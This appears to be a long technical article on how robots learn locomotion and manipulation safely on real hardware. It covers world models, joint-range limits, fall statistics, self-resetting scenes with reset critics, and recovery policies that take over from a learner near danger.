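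The policy that stood the robot up after a fall also came from a simulator, where Smith, Levine and other colleagues had trained it for an earlier project. The A1 in *A Walk in the Park* could therefore get up reliably before it learned to walk.

Despite the tuning in simulation, the team still needed some trial and error on the physical A1, where they discovered the diving and the need for a lower crouch.

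### Learning from predicted steps

Wu and colleagues used Dreamer, an algorithm that had already done well in video games. It learns a world model made of four networks. An encoder compresses the robot's sensor readings into a code. A dynamics network predicts the next code from the current code and an action, and a reward network predicts the score. A decoder turns codes back into sensor readings, which helps train the other networks and lets people see what the model predicts.

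Training then alternates between real and predicted experience:

1. The robot acts with its current policy, and the system stores what happened.
2. The world model trains on stored sequences, which improves its predictions.
3. The policy chooses actions inside the model. Starting from a stored situation, the model predicts the result of each action for about 16 steps, which is less than a second of walking. A critic estimates the reward beyond that point.
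4. The policy shifts towards the actions that scored well in these predictions.

The researchers call the predicted sequences *imagined rollouts*. One graphics processor can process about 16,000 predicted states at once, so the policy gets far more practice than the robot could provide. The team prevents the policy's training from altering the world model, which could otherwise drift towards predicting that the policy's actions always turn out well, even when they wouldn't. One program controls the robot while another does the learning, so the robot never has to wait for training.

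### From its back to a walk in an hour

The A1 in *DayDreamer* started on its back, and its reward had five parts. The first was for being upright, the next three were for holding the hips, shoulders and knees in a standing pose, and the fifth was for moving forward. Each part counted only while the robot satisfied all the earlier ones to at least 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Moving forward was worth 10 of the possible 14 points, so this condition kept the robot from earning them by thrashing about on the floor.

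In the first 5 minutes the robot rolled off its back and landed on its feet. It took another 20 minutes to learn to stand. After about an hour it was moving forward at the desired speed with a pronking gait, a series of hops on all four legs. The researchers then started knocking it over with a large pole. Within 10 more minutes of training it could withstand light pushes, and after hard ones it quickly rolled back onto its feet.

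This robot needed no separate reset policy because getting up was part of the task. Wu and colleagues describe the training as reset-free, but people still had to move the robot, without changing its pose or direction, whenever it reached the end of the available space. It therefore needed less human help than the Minitaur did in 2018, but somebody had to be in the room for the whole hour.

The walking result comes from one training run. The graph of that run marks each time the robot fell on its back, which *A Walk in the Park* doesn't do, but one run isn't enough to tell how much the number of falls would vary.

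For comparison, the researchers also trained SAC on the same task. It learned to roll over but never to stand or walk, and a person once had to free the robot's legs after they locked. An A1 can still learn to walk quickly without a world model. *A Walk in the Park* used a variant of SAC and needed only 20 minutes because it added extra critic updates, limited the joints to a narrow range, and only required the robot to walk. The two projects differ in so many ways that their training times don't show which approach learns faster.

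### Longer training on robot arms

Wu and colleagues used the same settings on three other robots. One of them, an industrial UR5 arm, learned to move balls from one bin to another using camera images. It earned 1 point for grasping a ball, lost 1 for dropping it back in the same bin, and earned 10 for dropping it in the other. It made little progress for about two hours because it rarely earned points. After 8 hours it was moving 2.5 balls a minute, close to the rate of a person steering the arm with a joystick. Two methods without a world model learned only to pick up a ball and immediately drop it back in the same bin.

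A cheaper arm, the XArm, learned a similar task with a soft object in 10 hours and reached 3.1 objects a minute. The researchers tied the object to the gripper with a string to keep it from getting stuck in a corner of the bin, and the arm sometimes used the string to pull it out. They also simplified the UR5's task. The arm could move up and down only while holding an object, and the gripper opened automatically above the correct bin. These restrictions shorten the search and probably also prevent many collisions with the bin.

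The researchers warn that hours of training on hardware cause wear, which may require human intervention or repair. A world model reduces the number of real movements a robot needs, but at 2 actions a second the UR5 still made more than 50,000.

### Whether a world model is a simulator

Wu and colleagues say they trained their robots without simulators, yet they also describe the world model in *DayDreamer* as "a fast simulator of the environment". Both statements are reasonable. Like a simulator, the world model predicts what an action will do and lets a policy practise without moving the robot, but it starts with random values and learns only from what has happened to that particular robot. People write the laws of motion into a physics simulator, so it can compute what happens when a robot steps off a table even if no robot has ever done so.

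A world model can also learn from a physics simulator. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains one model for a family of four-legged robots in 4,096 parallel simulated environments, then trains policies inside the model and runs them on real robots. Such a model is a learned copy of the simulator and can reproduce its errors. A policy described as "trained in a world model" therefore may or may not have learned from hardware data.

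The main safety weakness of a model learned on one robot is that it can't predict a danger that is absent from its data. Suppose an A1 has trained only on a level floor, and someone moves it to the top of a staircase. The model was trained on thousands of steps in which the ground continued, so it will probably predict more ground. If so, the policy can practice walking over the edge in the model any number of times without a predicted fall, and it won't learn to avoid the edge.

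After the robot has fallen a few times, the policy can practise avoiding similar falls in the world model instead of on hardware. This can reduce repeated accidents, but the first accident of each kind still has to happen on the robot, unless the data or knowledge comes from elsewhere.

The *DayDreamer* experiments include some mild examples of this weakness. In one predicted sequence, an orange ball turned green. The XArm trained after dark, and its performance collapsed at sunrise, when strong sunlight fell across the camera image. It recovered after about five more hours of training. That delay is tolerable when a mistake only means a dropped toy, but a robot near a staircase could fall before it adapts.

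### Adding known physics to the model

One remedy is to write in the physics that people already know. Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data*, did this for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot similar to the A1. They start from the standard equation of motion:

M(q)·q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) = B·τ + τᵉ

Here q is the robot's position and joint angles, with one dot for their speed and two for their acceleration. The terms on the left describe the body's mass, the forces due to its own rotation, and gravity. On the right, B·τ is the effect of the motors, and τᵉ is everything else, mainly the ground pushing on the feet. The robot's design determines every term except τᵉ, so a network only has to learn τᵉ from data.

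The Go1 learned to move at 0.98 m per second on hard ground and 0.53 on memory foam, each from 18,000 steps. That is almost the same number of steps as in *A Walk in the Park*. Training took three minutes instead of 17 because the Go1 received 100 commands a second instead of 20, and the three minutes count only data collection. Still, the Go1 moved many times faster than the robot in that paper, so it learned much more from its steps. It also had a built-in pattern for stepping on the spot, which the policy adjusted.

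The researchers also limited random exploration to the model's predictions, while the Go1 itself always carried out the policy's average action. When they added random noise to the real commands, the robot behaved unacceptably erratically. Many methods need that noise to collect varied data for the world model, but Levy and colleagues found that the built-in physics made up for its absence. The robot still fell often at first, and its policy became robust only after about a minute and a half of data.

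This project also made limited use of a simulator, Brax. The researchers used it to compute the known terms of the equation and to compare their model with purely learned ones. When they lowered the simulated friction and ground stiffness by 25%, their model predicted the robot's motion much better than the purely learned models did. But the model relies on sensors in the robot's body and has no camera. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot predict obstacles or changes in the type of ground, so it still could not predict the staircase.

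### How the two A1 robots were protected

Neither of the 2022 systems has a safety critic or a recovery policy. Their protections are simpler.

| | Smith and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Joint targets | narrow range around a crouch | no narrow range reported |
| Getting up after a fall | separate policy, trained in simulation | part of the task the robot learns |
| Jerky commands | damping of the joints | damping of the joints and a filter on motor commands |
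| Padding | printed shell, foam tiles indoors | printed shell |
| Edge of the training area | a person lifts the robot | a person moves the robot |

Only the narrow joint range limits what the robot can try. The other measures reduce the damage after a bad choice or help the robot recover from it.

The filter in *DayDreamer* protects the motors, as the Minitaur's does. Smith and colleagues found in simulation that such a low-pass filter slowed learning. A filtered command blends the latest action with earlier ones, so the same action in the same observed state can move the leg differently depending on the actions before it. This inconsistency means the robot needs more data to learn. Their paper doesn't make clear whether the real A1 ran with a filter.

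Later tests found that filtering can also reduce falls, which a measurement of learning speed alone would miss. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) compared filters on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot performed well without a filter, and a low-pass filter reduced its falls but made it perform worse. The team chose the One-Euro filter as a compromise because it smooths slow movements heavily and leaves fast ones almost untouched. This suits learning on hardware, since jitter does the most harm early on, while a robot that can already walk needs quick reactions.

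### Widening the range as the robot learns

The narrow joint range also limits how well a robot can ever walk. In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith and colleagues trained a Go1 for 80,000 steps, or roughly 80 minutes. With the fixed range from *A Walk in the Park*, the robot improved quickly, then levelled off at 0.44 m per second. When the range could widen during training, the robot reached 0.62 m per second. With no limits, it moved too violently for them to collect even a small amount of data.

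Their method replaces the fixed limit with a penalty. The policy maximises

Q(s, a) − 10 · Σ max(0, |aᵢ| − ε)

where aᵢ is the target for joint i, measured from the default pose, and ε is the current range. If ε is 0.3 and the policy wants to move a joint by 0.5, the action loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. The range grows a little at every step. Meanwhile a second network predicts the result of each action, and if its error passes a threshold, the range shrinks by a tenth, say from 0.30 to 0.27. The robot thus makes bigger movements where its surroundings are familiar and smaller ones when something unexpected happens. The method detects the unexpected only after it has happened, however, so it can't prevent the first slip on a new surface.

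In simulation, the researchers compared limiting the robot's movement with the method of Ha and colleagues, in which a critic learns to predict trouble. On the Go1, the critic needed tens of thousands of steps before its predictions were useful. A robot that learns to walk in 20,000 steps would already have had most of its falls by then. A limit on movement doesn't have to be learned, because people already know that small movements around a standing pose rarely cause a fall.

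How the limit is enforced also matters. When the researchers capped joint targets at the limit instead of penalising those beyond it, the simulated robot fell more often. When they subtracted the penalty from the reward, the robot learned to earn a high score without moving forward.

A robot with wider limits can also be more vulnerable to faults. The researchers imitated a fault by freezing one hind-leg joint after the robot had been trained. The policy with narrower limits coped much better at first, but a few minutes of extra training let the policy with wider limits catch up.

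Smith and colleagues also note that each fall does some physical damage and takes 5 to 10 seconds, in which the robot could have completed 100 to 200 steps. Large jumps in the joint targets produce high torques, which can cause significant damage over time even if the robot never falls.

### Counting the falls

*Gait in Eight* reports the number of falls in each hardware run, which the 2022 papers do not. Bohlinger and colleagues trained the HoneyBadger, a 12 kg four-legged robot, with CrossQ, a variant of SAC that normalises signals inside the critic differently and learns quickly with only one update per step. In simulation, CrossQ learned a good gait in about a minute of training, while DroQ needed nearly five times as long. Because CrossQ needs less computation, the robot could also take 40 actions a second instead of 20.

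They tried two forms of control. In one, the policy sets joint targets within a limited range, as on the A1. In the other, a built-in rhythm makes the robot trot on the spot, and the policy adjusts where the feet go.

| Place and task | Method | Top speed (m/s) | Falls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, forward | SAC with 20 updates per step, joint targets | 0.013 | 43 | 40 min |
| Office, forward | CrossQ, joint targets | 0.85 | 15 | 25 min |
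| Office, forward | CrossQ, built-in trot | 0.3 | 38 | 30 min |
| Cobblestones, forward | CrossQ, joint targets | 0.25 | 19 | 19 min |
| Cobblestones, forward | CrossQ, built-in trot | 0.33 | 39 | 17 min |
| Cobblestones, all directions | CrossQ, joint targets | none | 6 | 25 min |
| Cobblestones, all directions | CrossQ, built-in trot | 0.25 forward, 0.15 sideways | 43 | 33 min |

The title refers to the 8 minutes of movement in each forward run. People spent the rest of the time standing the robot up, turning it around at the edge of the area, and handling safety stops when a joint neared its limit.

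The robot fell least in the run where it learned only to stand still, so a low fall count means little without knowing what the robot achieved. The SAC result of 43 falls isn't a fair test of *A Walk in the Park*, because this version of SAC made 20 updates per step without the normalisation that Smith and colleagues had found so important.

Simulation also mispredicted which form of control would be safer on hardware. The simulated robot with the built-in trot never fell during training, while the one with joint targets fell several times. On hardware, the built-in trot led to about twice as many falls as joint targets did, largely because it kept pushing the joints towards their limits and setting off the safety stops.

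The HoneyBadger's best run had 15 falls in 20,000 steps, or 0.75 per thousand. The Minitaur's 2020 session had 49 falls and flips in about 60,000 steps, or about 0.8 per thousand. Faster learning may therefore have reduced the HoneyBadger's total falls by reducing the number of training steps, with each step about as risky as before. But these are different robots with different definitions of a fall, so the similar rates may be a coincidence.

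### Robots that can't afford to fall

A dozen or more falls are acceptable for a small four-legged robot in a plastic shell. Smith and colleagues say that their widening range isn't a proper safety mechanism, because it doesn't aim to prevent every failure, and that this could be a more serious problem for larger robots.

Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) point out in *SLowRL* that learning in about 20 minutes with a restricted range of actions relies on the robot being stable whenever it stands still within that range. A four-legged robot in a crouch usually is, but many two-legged robots have to keep adjusting their balance to stay upright, so small random movements around a standing pose can topple them.

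Another option is to accept the fall and make it less destructive. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a system, tested on a real Unitree G1, that predicts when a humanoid robot is going to fall and then moves its body to limit damage to its components. The protective policy took about 280 hours of GPU computing to prepare, so it has to be in place before the robot starts learning to walk.

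## Manipulation robots that learn to reset their own scene

A four-legged robot that falls can often get up by itself, but a robot arm that pushes a block off the table usually has no way to fetch it. The arm can keep moving, but it learns nothing more about pushing blocks until somebody puts the block back, which may not happen until morning if the robot is running unattended overnight.

Resets matter for safety as well as for labour. The robot loses only a little time when it can undo an action, but an action it can't undo ends unattended training and may also have destroyed something. *Leave no Trace*, the 2017 paper on learned resets, therefore treats a sequence of actions as safe if the robot can reverse it. The alternative is to list every action the robot should avoid, but such lists soon need many exceptions; in the paper's example, a robot should never hit itself except when clapping.

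Learning to reset a scene can be as hard as learning the task itself. *Self-Improving Robots*, a Stanford AI Lab blog post, gives the example of a robot learning to open a door, which has to close the door after every attempt. The post adds that hand-written reset routines are often brittle.

### A reset policy with a veto

The method in *Leave no Trace* trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return the scene to its starting state. Each has its own reward and critics. In a simulated pushing task, for example, the forward policy's reward increases as a puck nears its goal, and the reset policy's reward increases as the puck nears its starting position. Because learning is off-policy, both can train on the same experience.

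The reset policy's critic also acts as a safety check. Suppose the reset reward is 1 when the scene is back in its starting state and 0 otherwise. The critic's value Q_reset(s, a) then estimates the probability that the reset policy could still restore the scene if the robot took action a in state s. Training uses this estimate as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The system looks up Q_reset for that action and compares it with a threshold, Q_min.
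3. If the value is below the threshold, the robot does not carry out the action, and the reset policy takes control. The paper calls this an *early abort*.
4. If the value is high enough, the robot acts, and the forward policy proposes its next action.
5. If the reset policy fails to restore the scene in N consecutive attempts, the system asks for a manual reset.

This system blocks the action before the motors move and uses the reset policy as a recovery policy. The Minitaur had no such check, because its tilt constraint affected only later updates.

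The permitted region grows during training. At first the reset policy can return only from states close to the start, so the forward policy can't go far. As the reset policy improves, its critic's estimates rise and aborts happen further from the start. The researchers used this effect in a simulated peg task by making insertion the reset task and starting with the peg in the hole. The forward policy pulled the peg out a little further each time before an abort, so the reset policy practised insertion from increasing distances. A learner that practised only insertion, always starting with the peg outside the hole, never solved the task.

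### Three critics and one risky push

A single critic can be badly wrong about an action unlike any the robot has tried. *Leave no Trace* therefore trains a group of critics, usually 20, each starting from different random values. Their estimates tend to be similar where the critics have plenty of data and to differ where they have little. The paper tests three ways of turning these estimates into a decision.

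Suppose there are three critics, the threshold is 0.4, and the robot is about to push a cup near the edge of a table. The critics put the chance of a successful reset at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. For a harder push, they give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. (All the numbers are invented for the example.)

| Rule | Value compared with 0.4 | Gentle push | Harder push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | the highest | 0.9, go ahead | 0.5, go ahead |
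| Realist | the average | 0.6, go ahead | 0.3, abort |
| Pessimistic | the lowest | 0.2, abort | 0.1, abort |

The averaging rule permits the gentle push because two critics' high estimates outweigh the third's low one. The pessimistic rule aborts the push, whether the low estimate reflects something the third critic learned about table edges or is left over from its random starting values.

This caution can hinder exploration early in training, when almost everything is unfamiliar and at least one critic is likely to give a low value. In a small grid world, the pessimistic and averaging rules failed to solve the task at higher thresholds, and only the optimistic rule explored efficiently. In the simulated robot tasks, however, the choice of rule made little difference. The researchers suggest that using several critics helps mainly by making predictions in new states less biased, whichever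 rule combines them.

### Pucks and cliffs in simulation

All the experiments in *Leave no Trace* ran in simulation. In the grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. Three of the five simulated robot tasks had states the robot could not leave. In one, an arm could knock a puck out of its workspace, and in the other two, a running or walking robot could go over a cliff.

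On the puck-pushing task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than a standard learner that was reset after every attempt, but it eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets. The running robot needed about a tenth as many manual resets as the standard learner and ended with a much higher reward, probably because it spent less of its training time at the bottom of the cliff. Allowing four reset attempts instead of one before a manual reset cut the puck task's manual resets by a further factor of 2.5 and lowered the reward by less than a quarter. With only one critic, the arm failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

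These figures are medians of the successful runs, out of five per setting. Excluding failed runs makes the results look slightly better than they were, although in most experiments every run succeeded.

Zhu and colleagues list three obstacles to using the method on hardware. It needs an exact reward, a reliable way to detect whether a reset has worked, and a person to step in after repeated failures. The 2017 paper acknowledges the second problem. The puck's exact position is available in a simulator, but a real robot must use noisy sensors to determine whether the scene has been reset.

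Later hardware systems also alternated between doing a task and undoing it, but none of the five described below uses a reset critic to veto actions beforehand. They switch policies after a fixed number of steps or at the end of an attempt. Evidence from real robots therefore supports the labour-saving part of *Leave no Trace* much better than the safety part.

### A hand that disturbs its own work

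Without resets, a robot can also stop learning because it has succeeded. In a simulated game from *Leave no Trace*, a learner without a reset policy caught a ball in a cup and kept it there to earn the maximum reward, so it got no more practice at catching. Zhu and colleagues saw the same problem in their simulated object-moving task. The learner stayed near the goal during training and scored well, but the finished policy did badly when the object started somewhere else.

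Learning without resets was harder from camera images. When the learner received the object's exact position and an exact reward, removing resets raised the number of samples it needed from about 200,000 to 500,000. When it learned from images, it needed about 800,000 samples with resets and failed without resets.

R3L replaces the reset policy with a *perturbation controller*, a policy rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. For example, the task policy turns a valve to the goal position, the perturbation controller turns it to a new position, and the task policy tries again from there. The robot doesn't have to restore a particular starting state, so nobody has to build a detector for successful resets. The task reward comes from a classifier trained on 200 pictures of the finished task, which take less than an hour to collect.

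A physical three-fingered hand called D'Claw learned to turn a valve and to slide four beads along a rod, with an ordinary camera as its only sensor. It trained unattended, with no manual resets. One task took about 5 hours and the other about 17, though the paper is inconsistent about which. After about 20 hours, the bead policy succeeded in more than 80% of its test trials, compared with 10% for random movements.

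The fixtures account for much of that zero. The valve could only turn and the beads could only slide along a rod, so the hand could not lose either. The harder task, moving a loose object around a 30 cm box, ran only in simulation. On an open table, a perturbation controller could knock a cup onto the floor, because it is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states.

### Five tasks that restore one another

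A loose object needs more than one kind of reset. If a hand drops an object while turning it, the robot has to bring the object back to the middle of the table, pick it up and turn it over before continuing. In *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (2021), Gupta, Yu and colleagues made each of these steps a task with its own policy, so that completing one task prepares the robot to start the next. The scheduler that chose the Minitaur's walking direction works on the same principle.

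Their robot was a four-fingered hand on an arm, with 22 joints in total, and its object was a three-pronged valve, this time unattached. The researchers wrote the rules for choosing the next task by hand:

- If the valve is more than 15 cm up and the wrist is turned upright, practise rotating the valve in the palm.
- If the valve is up but the wrist isn't upright, practise flipping it into the palm.
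- If the valve is down and within 10 cm of the centre, practise lifting it.
- If it is further away, practise recentring it. If the robot has just tried that, disturb the valve at random instead.

A drop during the last task therefore starts a round of practice at the earlier ones. At first the robot spent most of its time recentring. After about 60 hours without human intervention, it succeeded at rotating the valve in its palm about 70% of the time. In a second experiment, the robot learned to pick up a pipe and insert it into a hose fitting on the wall. After about 25 hours, again without intervention, it succeeded more than 60% of the time.

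Gupta and colleagues describe the training as free of special instrumentation, but a motion-capture system tracked the valve. They also simplified some movements by scripting the arm while the hand learned to lift, and by keeping the fingers still during pipe insertion. They split insertion into an approach and a final push to reduce collisions with the wall. Their robot hand was unusually durable and could work for more than 100 hours in tasks with heavy contact without breaking. Earlier projects had used a scripted second arm to put a dropped object back.

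The researchers compared their method with others only in simulation, on tasks such as inserting a light bulb into a lamp. Neither a single reset policy nor a perturbation controller could master the longer chains of tasks. The single reset policy probably failed because it has to learn the whole way back, while each policy in the chain has to learn only one short step.

The chain still covers only the situations its designers thought of. By the rules above, a valve on the floor counts as off-centre, so the robot would alternate between recentring and random disturbance for as long as the valve stayed there. The object must also survive repeated drops over sixty hours of practice.

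### Old data and a person every half hour

The hand needed 60 hours partly because it learned every step from scratch. In *Don't Start From Scratch*, Walke, Yang and colleagues (2022) first trained a cheaper robot arm on data from other tasks. To collect the data, they ran a simple scripted program that moved toys and other objects into and out of containers. The program often failed, succeeding only 35% of the time in the main scene, but offline learning (training on stored data without moving the robot) could still extract useful skills from its attempts. Because the program moved objects both ways, the data also contained examples of resetting.

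For a new task, the arm started with one blend of these skills for doing the task and another for resetting the scene, then improved both through practice. For four tasks that differed more from the old data, the researchers added about 40 human demonstrations per task.

| Task | Successes before practice | Successes after practice | Practice trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy tiger into drawer | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 600 |
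| Toy elephant into pot | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 600 |
| Toy tiger onto lid | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 600 |
| Cup onto saucer | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 100 |
| Ring onto peg | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100 |
| Block into slot | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 100 |
| Pot onto stove | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 100 |

The reset skills improved as well. The robot's success rate at taking the elephant back out of the pot rose from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10. While practising with the ring, the robot also learned to shift it into a better position for grasping before trying again, which it had not done after offline training.

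A person reset the scene every 20 to 30 trials, or about every 20 to 30 minutes, which comes to 20 to 30 manual resets in a nine-hour run of 600 trials and 3 to 5 in a run of 100. Walke and colleagues say the method could in theory run without manual resets, but in practice objects got stuck where the arm could hardly reach them. The fixtures were a tray, a 3D-printed drawer and a toy kitchen, and a hand-designed vision system judged success.

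The MEDAL++ system in *Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), one of the papers behind the Stanford blog post, instead starts from demonstrations of both doing and undoing the task. Its reset policy tries to reach any of the states that the human expert passed through on the way to the goal, rather than a single starting state. The forward policy therefore practises from the beginning, halfway and just before the end. The demonstrations also keep the robot near useful states, whereas a robot that seeks novelty can wander far from them in a large workspace.

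A Franka arm practiced four tasks this way, including hanging a cloth on a hook, covering a bowl with a cloth and inserting a peg. Practice improved its success rate by 30% to 70% over a policy that only copied the demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues explain that people could still reset the scene at intervals, after which the forward policy began a new cycle. In their simulated tests, these resets came every 25,000 steps, compared with every 200 to 1,000 in ordinary training.

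### A language model that picks the next task

By 2026, robots could start from much broader policies, such as *vision-language-action models*, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one such model, π0.5, with 400 demonstrations and then let a Franka arm improve on it by practice. They argue that a robot able to restore any scene would already have most of the skills it is meant to learn. Their system, FIND, therefore avoids resets where possible by choosing a task that suits the current scene.

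The arm had eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. Before each attempt, a *vision-language model*, which answers questions about images, identified which tasks were currently possible. The system then chose one of them at random, favouring those the robot did badly. Each task's weight was 1 minus its success rate over the last 20 attempts, with a small minimum so that every possible task could still be chosen. For example, three possible tasks with success rates of 90%, 60% and 50% would have weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the robot would practise the last one half the time. After the attempt, the vision-language model compared pictures from before and after to judge whether it had succeeded, and this judgement provided the reward.

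The pretrained model stays unchanged while a small second policy learns corrections to its movements. The robot uses a correction only if a critic predicts that it will do better than the original movement. This resembles the veto in *Leave no Trace*, but the critic here predicts success at the task, so it would permit a correction that makes success more likely even if it also makes the robot more likely to break a mug.

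Over five runs on the real robot, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. The best vision-language model tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, chose a possible task in 96% of 100 test scenes and judged success correctly in all 100 pairs of pictures.

In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to restore the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in 7 it had moved objects into an arrangement it couldn't separate, and in 2 an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Walke and colleagues reset their scene less often in 2022, though they did so on a schedule and their robot practised one task at a time. The valve-turning hand of 2021 needed no help in 60 hours. Judging by these systems, better starting policies have so far widened the range of tasks but have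 not removed the need for a person nearby.

The rescues also show how much irreversibility depends on the robot. Only two of the 30 cases involved an object beyond the arm's reach. Fang and colleagues explain that in most of the others, a failed attempt had left the objects in positions that the training data barely covered. A more skilled arm might have recovered from many of these failures. The critic in *Leave no Trace* has the same limitation, because it estimates whether the current reset policy can restore the scene, not whether any policy could.

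### Damage that no policy can reverse

A reset critic learns from failed resets which states are irreversible. *Leave no Trace* acknowledges that the critic can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until the robot has reached that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. For example, after one cup has fallen off the left side of a table, the critic may also give low values to states near the right side.

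The pessimistic rule helps only if the critics' estimates for the unfamiliar action differ, which is not guaranteed. If all of them were trained on a thousand successful resets in the middle of the table, they may all output 0.9 at the edge. The world model that was never trained on staircases fails for the same reason.

Breakage is even harder to handle. In the 2017 pushing task, the reset reward depends on the puck's distance from its starting point, so a cracked puck back at the start would count as a perfect reset, and the critic would learn that cracking the puck is reversible. A better sensor might detect the crack, but the reset policy couldn't repair it. With N set to 4, a robot that broke a glass would attempt four resets before requesting human help.

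Reversible actions can also be unsafe. An arm that strikes somebody's hand and then returns to its starting position has still restored the scene, as measured by its reward. Some useful tasks, such as cracking an egg or gluing a handle, are irreversible by design. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not extend to tasks whose end state leads to no other useful task.

The hardware experiments show that robots can recover from many kinds of misplacement. They provide almost no evidence on whether a learned critic can prevent damage, because the objects (a valve, beads, a pipe, stuffed toys, cloth and cubes) were mostly hard to break.

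*Leave no Trace* suggests giving each type of manual reset its own penalty, but doesn't test the idea. A higher penalty for breakages would make the robot more careful after it first broke a glass. In an earlier approach, which Sharma and colleagues cite, the robot asks for help when it is stuck and learns to avoid such states. Its results come only from simulation, and the robot also has to get stuck before it can learn. A robot could learn about table edges cheaply by practising with plastic cups, but it wouldn't learn how tight a grip cracks glass.

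## Recovery policies that take over from the learner

Recovering is easier than resetting because the policy only has to reach a nearby safe state, from which the learner can continue the task. An arm that is about to knock over a glass only has to move away from it, whereas *Leave no Trace* would require it to be able to restore the whole scene. It is harder to decide when the recovery policy should take over and when it should give control back, because a late takeover doesn't prevent the accident and unnecessary takeovers deprive the learner of practice.

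### A critic trained on staged collisions

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, somebody has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before training can continue. The researchers therefore give the robot examples of constraint violations before it starts learning the task.

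The robot has two policies: a task policy that maximises the reward without considering safety, and a recovery policy that only minimises risk. The Minitaur had a single policy for both goals, with a multiplier to balance them. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that the two goals often conflict and that a policy trained on both can end up worse at the task.

A safety critic, trained first on the examples, estimates the risk of each action:

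Q_risk(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) · γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ]

Here cₜ is 1 if the robot is in violation at step t and 0 otherwise. In a violation, the value is 1 and the attempt ends. Otherwise, the first term is 0 and the value is the expected risk one step later, multiplied by a discount γ_risk between 0 and 1. Training therefore passes the risk of a collision back to the action before it, then to the one before that, and the risk gets a little smaller each time.

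At every step the task policy proposes an action, and the system compares its risk with a threshold ε:

- If Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε, the robot carries out the proposed action.
- If Q_risk(s, a_task) > ε, the robot carries out the recovery policy's action instead.

In one of the simulated navigation tasks, the discount was 0.8 and the risk threshold was 0.3. If the robot is certain to hit a wall in six steps, the risk is 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 and the task policy keeps control. At five steps, the risk rises to 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 and the recovery policy takes over.

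The estimate combines how soon a collision would happen with how likely it is. A 50% chance of a collision on the next step gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, almost the same as a certain collision four steps away. The physical robot used a discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05, which made it far more cautious about unlikely collisions. A certain collision five steps away still triggers a takeover (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.0503), but so does a 10% chance of a collision on the next step (0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055). With the simulated settings, that 10% chance would score 0.08, well below the threshold of 0.3.

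The critic estimates the risk of the task and recovery policies working together, because the recovery policy can always take over. A skilled recovery policy lowers the estimates and lets the learner go closer to danger. The system trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher risk estimate, much like the pessimistic rule in *Leave no Trace*.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. One is a neural network that learns to choose actions with a low Q_risk. The other uses a learned model of the robot's motion to predict the results of many action sequences and follows the one with the lowest total risk.

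The researchers caused the violations in the examples on purpose. For the navigation tasks and the physical robot, they started the robot in various places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where a gripper had to pull one block out of a group, a simple program guided the gripper towards the block, and random noise made it likely to topple something. On the physical robot, 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained violations. The method therefore still involves some accidents at first, but people can choose how they happen, for instance at low speed. The examples can also come from earlier tasks in the same surroundings.

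In tests on the block task, the system did much worse without this preparation, but 1,000 example steps worked nearly as well as 20,000. The critic and the recovery policy also keep learning during the task, and switching that off hurt performance much less than skipping the preparation.

### What the learner is told about a takeover

After a takeover, the system has to record which action led to the result. Suppose the task policy proposes moving right, towards an obstacle, and the recovery policy moves the robot left. If the record shows "left", the task policy learns about moving left but not about its own proposal, so it may keep proposing "right" indefinitely.

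Recovery RL therefore stores the task policy's proposed action, "right", with the result of the executed action. This makes the recovery policy part of the environment for the task policy, so choosing "right" at this spot moves the robot left and earns little reward. Without this relabelling, the simulated gripper rarely completed its task. The critic and the recovery policy instead train on the executed action.

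Relabelling doesn't stop the two policies from working against each other. If an obstacle stands directly between the robot and its goal, the task policy drives the robot forwards and the recovery policy drives it back, over and over. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a robot could get stuck like this even when both policies had finished training. They added a reward, given only in risky states, for the task policy when it proposes an action close to the recovery policy's. The task policy then learns to move away from the obstacle on its own.

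### Tests on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations, adding 1 to both numbers to avoid dividing by zero. In six simulated tasks, with ten runs per method, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The neural-network recovery policy did much worse than the planning one in the two block tasks, probably because planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

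The physical tests used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, expensive, cable-driven arms. The robot had to move its instrument tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles, and the policies' only input was an overhead camera image. Over three runs per method, the ratio was about three times the next best. The only other methods tested were a learner without constraints and one with a Lagrange multiplier.

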